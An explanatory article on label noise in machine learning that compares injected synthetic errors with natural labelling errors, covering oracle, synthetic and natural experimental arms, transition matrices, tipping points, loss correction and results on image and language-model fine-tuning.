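# Synthetic corruption and natural label errors: testing whether training noise harms a model

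## How the experiment works: known answers, injected errors and natural errors

In supervised learning, a model learns from examples paired with answers, called labels, such as a photograph and the name of the animal in it, a question and a good reply, or a product title and its category. The labels come from paid annotators, from rules of thumb (such as labelling a picture with the search term that found it) or from another model. A model that supplies labels is called the teacher, and the model that learns from them is the student. All these sources produce some wrong labels, which researchers call label noise. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, estimated that on average at least 3.3 per cent of the labels are wrong in ten widely used test sets, the data used to evaluate models.

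To test whether label errors harm a model, researchers start with data whose correct answers they know. They replace some answers with wrong ones according to a chosen rule, then compare a model trained on the altered data with one trained on the original. Errors introduced this way are called synthetic, while natural errors are those that annotators, heuristics or teacher models make during ordinary labelling. Most research on noisy labels has used synthetic errors, as Wei, Zhu and colleagues noted in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021), partly because their clean structure makes them easy to analyse. Natural errors tend to affect different examples and take different forms, so a model that performs well despite synthetic errors may still lose accuracy when trained on natural ones.

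### Why sorting the examples fails

Suppose a company trains a small model (the student) on 10,000 answers from a large one (the teacher), and an audit later finds that 1,500 of the answers were wrong. Did those errors make the student worse? The student will almost certainly do worse on the examples the teacher got wrong, and a student trained only on those examples will almost certainly do worse overall. Neither result would show that the errors caused the harm, because a teacher goes wrong mostly on hard inputs, and the student would have had trouble with those inputs even if every label had been correct.

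Hard examples and mislabelled examples are also difficult to tell apart from the outside. *Differences Between Hard and Noisy-labeled Samples* (2023) describes datasets with controlled amounts of difficulty and of label noise. A model's loss (its penalty for a poor prediction) and its confidence moved in the same direction with both, so a filter that discards high-loss examples as probable mistakes will discard correct, difficult ones too. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) reports a related test on preference data, in which each example is a pair of replies with a mark for the better one. Training on the hardest pairs lowered performance, and mislabelling was a natural suspect. Swapping the labels on the hardest 40 per cent did not relieve the drop. (The test is a blunt one. If a third of those pairs carried the wrong label, swapping all of them would spoil two correct labels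 for every one it repaired.)

The company wants to know how its model compares with the one it would have had if the 1,500 labels had been correct. Statisticians write this as a difference between potential outcomes, and *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (2025) applies the notation to model training. The effect of a treatment is Y(1) − Y(0), the outcome with the treatment minus the outcome without it, and for any finished model only one of the two has happened. A doctor cannot observe both outcomes in the same patient, but an engineer can train the model again. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) define the causal effect of a property of the training data as the measurable change in behaviour after a controlled edit to that property. They add that the property need not be the only cause.

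### Three arms

To measure harm, the experiment needs an oracle, a source that gives the correct answer for every training example. This may be a set of verified labels, a formal solver, or a model that the experimenters have designated as the standard. Learning theory uses the word more loosely. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) calls any source of examples an oracle, including a faulty one that corrupts the examples before the learner sees them.

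Each condition of the experiment is called an arm. Researchers usually run each arm with several random seeds, the numbers that fix a training run's random choices, such as the order of the examples. All the arms use the same inputs but different labels. In the oracle arm, every label is the oracle's answer. In the synthetic arm, a known rule has corrupted some of the correct labels. In the natural arm, the labels are those that people, heuristics or a teacher actually gave.

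In an invented example for the company's case, the teacher is wrong on 1,500 of 10,000 training examples, so the noise rate, the share of training examples whose label is wrong according to the oracle, is 15 per cent. For the synthetic arm, the engineers take the oracle's labels, pick 1,500 examples at random and give each a random wrong label. On a correctly labelled test set, the oracle arm scores 80 per cent, the synthetic arm 77 and the natural arm 70.

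| Contrast | Invented result | What it identifies |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle minus synthetic | 80 − 77 = 3 points | The effect of this injection rule at this noise rate |
| Oracle minus natural | 80 − 70 = 10 points | The effect of the teacher's actual errors |
| Synthetic minus natural | 77 − 70 = 7 points | The effect of the kind of error, with the noise rate held equal |

The answer to the company's question is 10 points. An engineer who ran only the synthetic arm would have estimated 3 points and might have decided that cleaning the labels was not worth the money. Both noisy arms have the same amount of noise, so the 7-point difference between them must come from where the teacher's errors fall, which wrong answers it gives, or both.

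To begin to separate these two features, the engineers could add a fourth arm that puts random wrong labels on the same 1,500 examples the teacher got wrong. If that arm scored 74 (again an invented figure), moving the errors onto the teacher's hard examples would account for 3 of the 7 points, and the teacher's particular wrong answers would account for the other 4. Making the two changes in the opposite order might divide the points differently, since the features can interact.

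*An Instance-Dependent Simulation Framework for Learning with Label Noise* (2021) also measures harm as test accuracy with clean labels minus test accuracy with noisy ones. The paper hypothesises that noise does more damage on easy tasks, because a few mislabelled points change little where the classes already overlap but a lot where they are well separated. If so, a loss of 10 points from 80 is a different finding from a loss of 10 points from 98, which is a reason to report both scores and not only the difference.

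Dong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating interatomic potential development through student-driven exploration and reliability-aware distillation*, ran the oracle and natural arms in materials science. Their models predict the forces on atoms, and their oracle is density functional theory (DFT), a slow calculation from the electronic structure. They adapted a large teacher to aluminium oxide with ten crystal configurations. Then they trained small students on 70 configurations labelled by either the teacher or DFT, using the same starting model and settings, in five repeats. When the 60 added configurations were crystals like those the teacher had been trained on, the two arms had almost equal errors. When the 60 were liquid or amorphous, the teacher's labels were less accurate, and students trained on them made markedly larger errors than students trained on DFT labels.

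In the natural arm, replacing ten of the teacher's labels with DFT labels still left the students' average force error about 7.5 per cent above that of students trained entirely on DFT labels. Retraining the teacher with the same ten DFT results and using it to relabel all 70 configurations cut the gap to 0.2 per cent. The teacher's errors evidently had a common source, which correcting ten labels in the students' data did not remove.

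### What the synthetic arm is for

Dong and colleagues injected no errors, but their result is still experimental because correcting a wrong label intervenes on the training data just as corrupting a correct one does. A team that has both natural labels and an oracle can learn how much its label errors harm the model without injecting synthetic ones.

Injecting errors is useful when the team wants to vary the noise rate. A natural dataset has one noise rate, which partial correction can only lower, whereas an injection rule can set it to 5, 20 or 60 per cent. A rule can also change one feature of the errors without changing the others, as in the invented fourth arm.

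Sometimes nobody knows the correct labels for data with natural errors. In *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction*, Dobles Montalvan, Mohsen and de Weerd (2026) worked with 870,514 apps whose labels record only whether an app had disappeared from the store. An app is labeled "removed" whether its developer withdrew it or Google expelled the developer. The team ran three detectors of suspicious labels and retrained without the flagged apps. No retrained version beat the baseline, and performance fell further as more apps were dropped. This result is hard to interpret because nobody had verified the reasons for the removals, so the test labels had the same defect as the training labels. A model that had become better at predicting policy violations might have scored no higher. To measure the effect of such errors, researchers have to inject similar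 ones into data with known answers.

### Controls

One arm is a matched control for another when the two differ only in the factor under test. The three arms should therefore have the same inputs, number of examples and number of training steps, and preferably the same starting weights and data order. Nadkarni and colleagues matched their training runs about as closely as is practical. They restarted the open language model OLMo 2 from a saved point in its training, with the same optimiser state (the running averages that steer each update) and the same documents in the same order, apart from the ones they had edited. They also tracked scores on a control group of test questions that the edits did not target. These scores barely changed, which is evidence that the edits affected the intended facts and not the model's general ability.

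Even so, exact repeats of a run gave different results, which the researchers attributed to the way training is spread over many processors. They therefore ran each condition several times. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026), a study of students with fewer than a billion parameters, found enough variation between seeds to recommend using more than three. Suppose the company's scores within an arm have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The difference between two single runs then has a standard error of about 2.1 points, so the 3-point effect of the synthetic errors could easily be due to chance. With five seeds per arm, the standard error falls to about 0.95 points.

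A model's score can also vary between runs of the same test. In *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026), one unchanged model scored 46.7, 40.0 and 40.0 per cent on three passes through the same 30 competition problems, a difference of two problems. The study also had five matched comparisons, all pointing the same way. If the true effect were zero, all five would agree in direction with probability 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 0.063, so even full agreement misses the usual 0.05 threshold in a two-sided test.

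The test labels must also be correct. If the company had graded its students against the teacher's answers, 15 per cent of which were wrong, a perfect student would have scored 85 and a student that copied every mistake would have scored 100. The natural arm could then score higher because of its errors. Northcutt and colleagues found a milder form of this problem in image recognition. On the mislabelled test images, the models that scored best against the original labels scored worst against the corrected ones. Model rankings on the whole ImageNet set hardly changed after correction, but a rise of just 6 per cent in the prevalence of originally mislabelled images would have put the small network ResNet-18 ahead of the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels.

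Many teams delete suspected errors instead of correcting them. Deletion also shrinks the dataset, so the experiment needs a control arm that deletes the same number of examples at random. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) flagged examples based on how each one would change the trained network, then retrained without them using the original recipe and seed. Accuracy rose by an average of 11.6 points over 22 noisy image settings with five runs each. Deleting the same number of examples at random changed accuracy by between −1.7 and +1.8 points, so the gain came from which examples they removed.

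A deletion arm still cannot replace the oracle arm, because removing the teacher's 1,500 errors would also remove 1,500 mostly hard inputs, which the student would then never see with the right answer. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a classifier simple enough for exact calculation and found that the ranking of examples by influence differs depending on whether influence is measured by removing examples or by giving them more weight. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to change how often a language model declines to answer unanswerable questions by intervening in different ways on the same 2.5 per cent of its fine-tuning examples. Deleting the examples or doubling their weight had weak and erratic effects, while rewriting the responses moved the behaviour in the intended direction. Their rewrites inserted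 the target behaviour, which is more forceful than correcting an error, but the difference in results is a good reason to treat deletion and correction separately.

The last control is to check that the corruption took place. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (Ballı, 2026) describes what can happen without this check. The project studied language models that judge other models' answers. For each of several hundred Turkish passages, the model DeepSeek was supposed to write one faithful answer and one wrong answer, and three judges then had to pick the faithful one. One judge, GLM, did so 64 per cent of the time, against 96 per cent on an English benchmark. The 32-point gap looked like a weakness in Turkish. It held when the sample grew from 50 items to 500, and Ballı found a plausible mechanism for it. When Gemini wrote the answers instead of DeepSeek, GLM's score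 rose to 100 per cent, which seemed to show an interaction between the writer and the judge.

Ballı then read the items and found that the software had applied a limit of five tokens (word fragments), meant for the judges' one-letter verdicts, to DeepSeek's answers as well. None of the supposed wrong answers was a proper wrong answer. Of these, 81.0 per cent began with a cut-off pleasantry such as "of course", 12.2 per cent repeated the correct answer word for word, and the rest were other fragments. With separate limits, 98.8 per cent of the items were valid and GLM's score on DeepSeek's items rose to 100 per cent. Larger samples, replication, a mechanism and a controlled swap had all strengthened belief in an effect that did not exist, because all of them were based on the judges' verdicts rather than on the items.

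The corpus was for evaluation, but a synthetic arm whose wrong answers come from a prompt can have the same fault. Errors made by a fixed rule are much easier to check. Ballı had a script change the first number in each of 50 sentences, but made it silently skip 20 of them. Comparing each sentence with its original caught all 20, though this check shows only whether the text changed, not whether the new text is a believable mistake. For generated errors, Ballı recommends reading 15 to 20 items per condition before computing any statistic. If a share p of the items is faulty, the number of items to read for a probability C of finding at least one faulty item is ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p). That gives 13 items for 99 per cent confidence when 30 per cent are faulty, and 44 when 10 per cent are. Reading 20 items would miss a 10 per cent fault about one time in eight.

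Researchers can report the same kind of check for a training experiment in a line or two. *ErrOPD* (2026) trained teachers to end a list too early and confirmed that they did so in 19 to 22 per cent of samples, compared with at most one in 808 for the students. Researchers should also check the oracle, because an automatic grader that rejects correct answers will put them in the arm meant for incorrect ones.

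### Kinds of error and the transition matrix

To describe an injection rule exactly, researchers use a transition matrix. For K classes it is a K-by-K table with the entries

T_ij = P(recorded label j given true label i).

Each row of T belongs to one true class and sums to 1. The diagonal entry T_ii is the probability that an example of class i is labeled correctly, so the noise rate is the average of 1 − T_ii over the classes, weighted by how common each class is.

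The simplest rule is symmetric noise, which changes a label to any other class with equal probability. With K classes and a noise rate of ε, every diagonal entry of the transition matrix is 1 − ε and every other entry is ε/(K − 1). If a script redraws 40 per cent of the labels from all ten classes, including the true one, the noise rate is 36 per cent, because a tenth of the redraws return the true label. Symmetric noise is unusually mild, since the correct label remains the most common one in each class while ε is below (K − 1)/K.

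In class-dependent noise, the probability of an error depends only on the true class. In a dataset with equal numbers of cats, dogs and trucks, symmetric noise at 20 per cent labels 80 per cent of cats correctly, 10 per cent as dogs and 10 per cent as trucks, and the other classes follow the same pattern. A labeller might instead label 30 per cent of cats as dogs and 30 per cent of dogs as cats, but label every truck correctly. The overall noise rate is still 20 per cent, but all the errors are between two similar classes.

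Instance-dependent noise lets the probability vary with the individual example as well, so the matrix becomes a function of the input, T_ij(x). Suppose half the cat photographs are sharp and the labeller calls 10 per cent of them dogs, while the other half are blurred and the labeller calls 50 per cent of them dogs. The average is 30 per cent, and the overall matrix is identical to the one before. What the matrix leaves out is that most of the errors sit on blurred pictures. (Older papers, Dobles Montalvan and colleagues note, speak of noise completely at random, noise at random and noise not at random for errors that depend on nothing, on the class, and on the example.)

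To compare natural and synthetic errors, Wei and colleagues collected human labels for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They measured the labels' transition matrix and drew synthetic labels from it, so the two sets matched in noise rate and in which classes were mistaken for which. When they split each class into five clusters of similar images, the pattern of human errors differed between clusters, while the pattern of synthetic errors hardly changed. A standard network trained on the synthetic version of the noisiest label set scored 9 points higher than one trained on the human version.

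Experimenters can also create instance-dependent errors on purpose. In *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026) degrade inputs by a known amount, with blur, fog or missing values, and have a pool of classifiers label them. They can optionally keep only the examples that every classifier labelled correctly beforehand, so that any later disagreement comes from the degradation. Co-Teaching and DivideMix, two popular methods for training on noisy labels, failed on these benchmarks in ways they did not at comparable noise rates when the errors came from fallible labellers instead of degraded inputs.

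## Random label flips and why models often survive them

Much of what researchers believe about label errors comes from experiments with symmetric noise. Two early experiments on image classifiers reached seemingly incompatible conclusions. In one, networks memorized random labels and did worse on new images as the noise rate rose. In the other, networks stayed accurate when wrong labels far outnumbered correct ones.

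### Two experiments that seemed to disagree

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) investigated why very large networks do well on new data, using random labels to test how much a network can memorise. They replaced each label in CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, with probability r, by a class drawn uniformly from all ten. At r = 1 the labels are unrelated to the images. A small version of the Inception network reached 100 per cent accuracy on these training labels, but its test accuracy was 9.78 per cent, about chance. With the true labels and the same settings, its test accuracy was 85.75 per cent. On ImageNet, a larger network reproduced 95.2 per cent of more than a million random labels from 1,000 classes.

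*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) sets out the classical view that a family of models simple enough to generalise well should be unable to fit random labels, so its training error on them should be high. These networks fit random labels with almost no training error, so a limited capacity to memorise could not explain their success on the true labels.

Intermediate values of r matter more for the study of label noise. The networks fitted the corrupted training set perfectly at every value, while test error climbed steadily towards 90 per cent as r increased. Zhang and colleagues concluded that a network learns whatever regularity remains in the labels and memorises the exceptions.

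In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) kept every correctly labelled image in the training set and added α more examples for each, every one with a label drawn at random from all the classes. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a four-layer convolutional network scored 91 per cent with α = 100, when only about 11 in every 101 labels were correct, compared with 10.1 if all had been random. A 101-layer network scored 85 per cent on CIFAR-10 with α = 10. On ImageNet with α = 5, the correct class was among an 18-layer network's first five guesses 70 per cent of the time. Simpler models were less robust, and a perceptron, which has no hidden layers, fell to 40 per cent on MNIST.

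*Beyond Synthetic Noise* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2020), which tested such findings on wrong labels from web searches, cited the pair as an example of contradictory results caused by a slight change in the noise distribution. That explanation is not quite right, because the two rules can produce exactly the same mix of labels. Rolnick and colleagues gave a random label to a share α/(1 + α) of their examples, which is the other group's rule with r = α/(1 + α). The rules differ in how many correct labels survive. The arithmetic for CIFAR-10 with α = 10, and so r = 10/11, is as follows.

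| | Replacing labels | Adding examples |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 50,000 | 550,000 |
| Labels kept correct on purpose | about 4,500 | 50,000 |
| Random labels correct by chance | about 4,500 | about 50,000 |
| Wrong labels | about 41,000 | about 450,000 |
| Noise rate | 82 per cent | 82 per cent |

Rolnick and colleagues noted this difference, and found that losing correct examples does more damage than gaining wrong ones. Their set-up differed in two other ways that may have helped. They chose the best of several learning rates (the size of each training step) for every noise level, whereas Zhang and colleagues kept their settings fixed. They also made the extra examples by reusing images, so one photograph of a cat might appear once as a cat and ten times with random labels. No network can reproduce contradictory labels for the same picture, so perfect memorisation was impossible.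 But reuse was probably not the main cause, because putting the random labels on fresh images gave essentially identical results in a check on MNIST with 2,500 correct labels.

The two experiments also measure different things. Zhang and colleagues compared an oracle arm with synthetic arms that had the same images and the same number of examples, so their experiment measures the harm done by wrong labels. The other experiment measures whether adding many nearly worthless labels spoils a good dataset. It mostly does not, though Rolnick and colleagues add that clean labels always work better than noisy ones when the quantity of data is the same.

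### Why the correct label keeps its lead

Suppose a model treats a group of cat photographs as alike and predicts whichever label is most common among them. With K classes and a noise rate of ε, symmetric noise leaves the correct label the most common one as long as

1 − ε > ε/(K − 1), which simplifies to ε < (K − 1)/K.

The limit is 90 per cent for ten classes, 99.9 per cent for 1,000, and only 50 per cent for two. The two-class limit applies when people mark the better of two replies and some of the marks are flipped.

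Real inputs can be ambiguous, but the argument still holds. Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise*, write the probability that an input x receives the label k as

P(recorded label k | x) = (1 − Kε/(K − 1)) · P(true class k | x) + ε/(K − 1).

Symmetric noise therefore multiplies every class's probability by the same number and then adds the same constant. Below the limit, that number is positive, so the classes keep their order and the best prediction stays the same for every input. Oyen and colleagues call the limit the tipping point. They trained a small network on artificial data with 100 training points per class, and its accuracy on clean test labels held up until roughly the predicted noise rate, then dropped steeply.

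Redrawing every label in CIFAR-10 produces a noise rate of exactly 90 per cent, so the networks of Zhang and colleagues were below the tipping point at every r less than 1. Their accuracy still fell as r rose, because the tipping point applies to unlimited data and they were trained on a limited set.

How much limited data matters depends on the correct label's expected lead over each wrong one, g = 1 − Kε/(K − 1) for K classes and noise rate ε. With ten classes and 80 per cent noise, 20 per cent of the labels are correct and each wrong class has 8.9 per cent, a lead of 11 percentage points. In a group of ten similar images, the expected lead is 1.1 labels with a standard deviation of 1.7, so a wrong label will often be the most common. In a group of 1,000, the lead is 111 labels with a standard deviation of 17, and the correct label is practically certain to be the most common. At 20 per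 cent noise, ten images are usually enough, because the expected lead is 7.8 labels with a standard deviation of 1.5. The lead grows in proportion to the number of labels and the random variation only with its square root, so the number of labels needed grows roughly as 1/g². A network that stores each label separately is in effect using groups of one, so it doesn't benefit from having more similar images.

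This rule of thumb agrees fairly well with what Rolnick and colleagues measured. In their design g = 1/(1 + α), so the whole training set should need to grow as (1 + α)² and the correct part of it as 1 + α. Going from α = 10 to α = 50 should then take about 4.6 times as many correct labels. On MNIST, their network needed five times as many to reach 90 per cent accuracy, 10,000 instead of 2,000. Including the random labels, the training set grew from 22,000 examples to 510,000.

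They also proposed that networks survive random labels because the labels' effects largely cancel during training. Each small training step changes the network's weights based on the average over a batch of examples. Random labels pull the weights in many directions, while correct labels pull the same way and add up. Larger batches made their networks more robust, and when they simulated an infinitely large batch, accuracy did not fall as α increased.

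### Correcting for unequal flip rates

How well wrong labels cancel out depends on their being spread over many classes. Oyen and colleagues show that if all the errors in a class go to a single wrong class, the tipping point is 50 per cent, however many classes there are. If the errors are spread evenly over s wrong classes, it is s/(s + 1). Similarly, when Rolnick and colleagues trained on MNIST with 20 noisy labels per correct one, skewing the errors towards particular classes made little difference until the most common wrong label was almost as frequent as the correct one.

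Class-dependent noise can also do harm below the tipping point, by moving the boundary between classes that overlap. If a labeller flips 30 per cent of the positives and 10 per cent of the negatives, an input that is truly positive with probability η gets a positive label with probability 0.6η + 0.1. This exceeds one half only when η is above two thirds, so a model that fits these labels will call an input negative even if it has a 60 per cent chance of being positive.

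If the flip rates are known, the learner can undo this shift. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, replace the usual loss with one whose average over the random flips equals the loss on the true label. Write ρ₊ and ρ₋ for the flip rates of positives and negatives, and L₊ and L₋ for the loss of a given prediction if the label is positive or negative. The corrected losses are

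recorded positive: [(1 − ρ₋)L₊ − ρ₊L₋] / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)

recorded negative: [(1 − ρ₊)L₋ − ρ₋L₊] / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋).

With flip rates of 0.3 for positives and 0.1 for negatives, a recorded positive is assigned a loss of 1.5L₊ − 0.5L₋ and a recorded negative a loss of 1.17L₋ − 0.17L₊. A true positive keeps its label 70 per cent of the time, so its average loss is 0.7(1.5L₊ − 0.5L₋) + 0.3(1.17L₋ − 0.17L₊). The L₋ terms cancel, leaving L₊, the loss for a clean label. Natarajan and colleagues also prove that a simpler remedy works, which is to weight mistakes on the two recorded classes differently (0.6 for positives and 0.4 for negatives in this example).

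The correction requires more data. The denominator 1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋ magnifies chance variation in the sample, and for two classes with equal flip rates it equals the lead g. At 40 per cent noise in both classes it is 0.2, so the part of the error bound that depends on sample size is five times larger, and offsetting that takes about 25 times as many examples. On a medical dataset of about 270 heart patients, the corrected method's accuracy fell from 83 per cent with 20 per cent noise to 57 per cent with 40 per cent noise. On a two-dimensional benchmark called "banana", accuracy fell only from 90.8 per cent without noise to 88.5 per cent with 40 per cent noise. Because the flip rates there were equal, the weighted method was identical to an ordinary support vector machine (a standard classifier), so the model stayed accurate without any correction.

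The proofs assume two classes and known flip rates that add up to less than 1, although in practice Natarajan and colleagues chose the rates by cross-validation on the noisy data. The proofs also assume that every example within a class is equally likely to have its label flipped, which is the condition natural errors are least likely to satisfy.

### The same 15 per cent in different places

A dataset might have ten classes, one correct answer for each input, and wrong labels on 15 per cent of its examples. A model trained on plenty of this data learns how often each label occurs for each kind of input and predicts the most common one. The distribution of the errors therefore determines how they affect the model's predictions.

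| Where the errors fall | Labels on the affected inputs | Share of inputs the model gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly over all inputs | 85% correct | None |
| On a quarter of inputs, spread over nine wrong answers | 40% correct, 6.7% for each wrong answer | None |
| On three eighths of inputs, all sharing one wrong answer | 60% correct, 40% wrong | None |
| On a quarter of inputs, all sharing one wrong answer | 40% correct, 60% wrong | 25% |

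Only the last arrangement does harm in the limit, and its 25-point drop is larger than the noise rate. The damage is greatest when a wrong answer takes just over half the labels on each affected input, so that 15 per cent noise spoils nearly 30 per cent of the inputs. More data of the same kind will only make the model more certain of the wrong answer. The correction of Natarajan and colleagues will not help either. In a two-class version of the example, with an average flip rate of 15 per cent in both classes, the corrected loss is still lowest when the model predicts each input's more common label, including on the quarter of inputs where that label is wrong.

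A test set with the same errors would hide the damage, because the model that is wrong on a quarter of the inputs would score 90 per cent on it, while a perfect model would score only 85.

Oyen and colleagues tested such arrangements on their artificial data. The most harmful rule flipped the points farthest from any class boundary, where the correct answer was clearest, and gave them the most plausible wrong label. It lowered accuracy substantially at noise rates of 10 and 20 per cent, far below the tipping point for random flips. They conclude that any test whose noise does not depend on the input is optimistic. They expect natural errors to gather near the boundaries instead, where inputs are ambiguous, and a model has less accuracy to lose there because its predictions were already uncertain. Each source of labels has to be measured to find out whether its errors resemble the harmless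 rows of the table or the harmful one.

### Errors that coincide with the learner's own

One way to measure this is to ask whether the labels are wrong on the same examples that the learner gets wrong by itself. Kaya, Elliott and Papadopoulos (2026), in *SIMIT*, define

δ = P(label wrong | learner wrong) − P(label wrong | learner right),

where "learner" means the model before it trains on the labels in question. If errors fall evenly, δ is zero. If the learner's own mistakes are exactly the quarter of inputs in the last row of the table, δ is 60 percentage points.

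Kaya and colleagues used the measure to compare methods of improving a model without human labels. Their base model, BAGEL-7B, answers questions about images. Several existing methods have the model sample many answers to a question, or judge its own answers, and then train it on the selected answers. In the method they propose, the model writes a similar question, decides on the answer, and then generates an image to match it. An outside model, Claude Sonnet 5, judged whether the resulting labels were correct. δ was between +22 and +79 points for the existing methods and −6.5 for the new one. The new method corrected 14.4 per cent of the questions the model originally got wrong, compared with 9.3 per cent for the best existing method. Both made 2 per cent of the originally correct answers wrong.

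One existing method shows what a high δ means in practice. On a benchmark of questions that blind people asked about their photographs, the base model too often called questions unanswerable. That reply won the vote in 99.2 per cent of training steps, so training mostly reinforced this tendency.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of δ, because the new method also had far fewer wrong labels overall (12 per cent, against 33 to 38 per cent). An experiment could isolate it by keeping the noise rate fixed and moving the errors onto or away from the learner's weak spots. The measure also does not account for whether the wrong label matches the learner's own wrong answer, and the second row of the table shows how much that can matter.

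### Flipped labels in language-model fine-tuning

Random replacement is still a common way to test language models. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) covers GPT-2 (124 million parameters), Qwen2 (500 million) and Llama-2 (7 billion) on three tasks with 10,000 or 20,000 training examples each. Label noise meant reversing the verdict on a review, replacing the answer to a question with one from elsewhere in the training data, or replacing a French translation with an unrelated French sentence. Two other arms kept the original answers and added typing or grammar mistakes to the inputs. All test data stayed clean. The table gives the scores for label noise, each on its task's own scale from 0 to 100.

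| Task | Model | Clean | 20% noise | 30% noise | 40% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review sentiment (accuracy) | GPT-2 | 91.3 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 75.5 |
| | Qwen2 | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 |
| | Llama-2 | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 |
| Question answering (F1) | GPT-2 | 35.5 | 33.7 | 32.6 | 31.6 |
| | Qwen2 | 68.0 | 60.9 | 51.9 | 49.7 |
| | Llama-2 | 85.7 | 79.0 | 52.2 | 73.9 |
| Translation (BLEU) | GPT-2 | 5.1 | 3.8 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
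| | Qwen2 | 44.8 | 43.5 | 42.4 | 42.7 |
| | Llama-2 | 52.0 | 51.9 | 50.0 | 50.4 |

Typing and grammar mistakes changed the score by less than three points in 53 of 54 comparisons, so wrong answers did much more harm than untidy inputs. The results across tasks partly fit the counting argument. Sentiment has two classes, so every error gives the same wrong answer, and 40 per cent noise is close to the tipping point. Unrelated French sentences have little in common, and the two larger models lost only about two points to them. Question answering fits less well, because its wrong answers were scattered too, yet Qwen2 lost 18 points.

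The smaller differences are unreliable because they come from single runs. When the researchers repeated the Llama-2 sentiment run at 40 per cent noise with three more seeds, accuracy was 95.7, 83.5 and 27.2 per cent. The first is slightly better than training on clean labels, and the last is well below chance. A team that ran only one seed could have reported either that 40 per cent noise is harmless or that it ruins the model.

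The study also compared two ways of choosing which reviews to flip. With 40 per cent of the labels flipped, GPT-2 scored 82.3 per cent when the flipped reviews were chosen at random and 75.5 per cent when they were the ones with the most influence on the model. The main results also give the 75.5 per cent figure, which suggests that the losses reported there, at least for GPT-2, come from flipping influential examples and overstate the effect of random flips.

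## Image labels: search-engine errors, crowd errors and random flips

The researchers in the previous section injected their own errors. Testing their results on natural errors requires data in which someone has checked every label, and large collections of web photographs lacked such checks. In 2020, Jiang and colleagues checked labels that came from an image search engine. Other groups have since paid crowd workers to relabel familiar pictures, or trained models to make humanlike mistakes.

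### Web errors against random flips

Jiang and colleagues started from two clean datasets. Mini-ImageNet has 100 classes of animals and everyday objects, and Stanford Cars has 8,144 training photographs of cars in 196 classes, one for each make, model and year. They ran Google image searches for every class and asked annotators whether each result's label was correct. Three to five people judged each image, and the majority decided. The annotators made about 800,000 judgements on 212,588 images and found that 67,029 of the images (32 per cent) had the wrong label.

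For the web arm, the team replaced a share of the original pictures in each class with wrongly labelled search results for that class. For the synthetic arm, they kept the original pictures and changed the same share of labels to another class at random. They did this at ten noise rates from 0 to 80 per cent and tested every network on clean images. The table shows results for networks trained from scratch, starting with random weights. Each score is the peak accuracy, the highest the network reached during training.

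| Noise rate | Cars, web errors | Cars, flips | Mini-ImageNet, web errors | Mini-ImageNet, flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.8 | 90.5 | 70.9 | 73.1 |
| 10% | 88.3 | 82.4 | 70.8 | 69.0 |
| 20% | 84.9 | 69.9 | 68.3 | 63.0 |
| 40% | 77.4 | 40.4 | 64.5 | 56.9 |
| 60% | 66.2 | 9.1 | 57.6 | 44.6 |
| 80% | 43.3 | 3.1 | 48.8 | 25.9 |
| Average of all ten rates | 77.7 | 53.8 | 64.9 | 58.3 |

Search-engine errors did much less harm than random flips. Researchers later found the opposite for named entities in text. The average differences are larger than most teams would see, because four of the ten noise rates are 40 per cent or higher. At 10 per cent noise, the difference is 5.9 points on Cars and 1.8 on Mini-ImageNet.

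The Mini-ImageNet arms also differ in size. The web arm has 50,000 images and the flipped arm 60,000, because some classes, such as hot dogs, had too few wrong search results. The flipped arm therefore scores 2.2 points higher without noise, so the raw scores understate how much more harm flips do than web errors. Compared with each arm's own clean score, 40 per cent noise lowers the score by 16.2 points with flips and 6.4 with web errors.

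On Cars, random flips ruin the network at noise levels far below the tipping point, which is 99.5 per cent for 196 classes. The dataset has only about 42 pictures per class, so this is the effect of limited data described in the previous section. But the shortage of correct pictures does not fully explain the collapse. At 50 per cent noise, both arms keep about 21 correct pictures per class, yet the network scores 70.6 per cent with web errors and 14.6 per cent with flips. Either the flips cause most of the damage or the wrong web pictures help somewhat. They might help because a Honda Accord labelled as a Honda Civic can still teach a network what cars look like. Training on only the remaining correct pictures would separate the two explanations, but Jiang and colleagues do not report that comparison.

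They also fine-tuned networks that had already trained on ImageNet. On Mini-ImageNet, these networks scored nearly the same with both kinds of error, 81.6 per cent with web errors and 82.3 with flips. But Mini-ImageNet's 100 classes come from ImageNet, so the networks had learned the classes from correct labels before they saw any wrong ones. The kind of error still mattered on Cars, whose classes are much finer than ImageNet's. Fine-tuned networks averaged 82.4 per cent there with web errors and 70.0 with flips.

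The near tie also depends on comparing the networks at their peak accuracy. By the end of training, the fine-tuned Mini-ImageNet networks averaged 75.1 per cent accuracy with web errors and 63.2 with flips. At 80 per cent noise, accuracy peaked at about 76 per cent with either kind of error, then fell to 64.6 with web errors and 19.7 with flips. A team needs clean labels to identify the peak and stop training there.

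### Early learning and robust training

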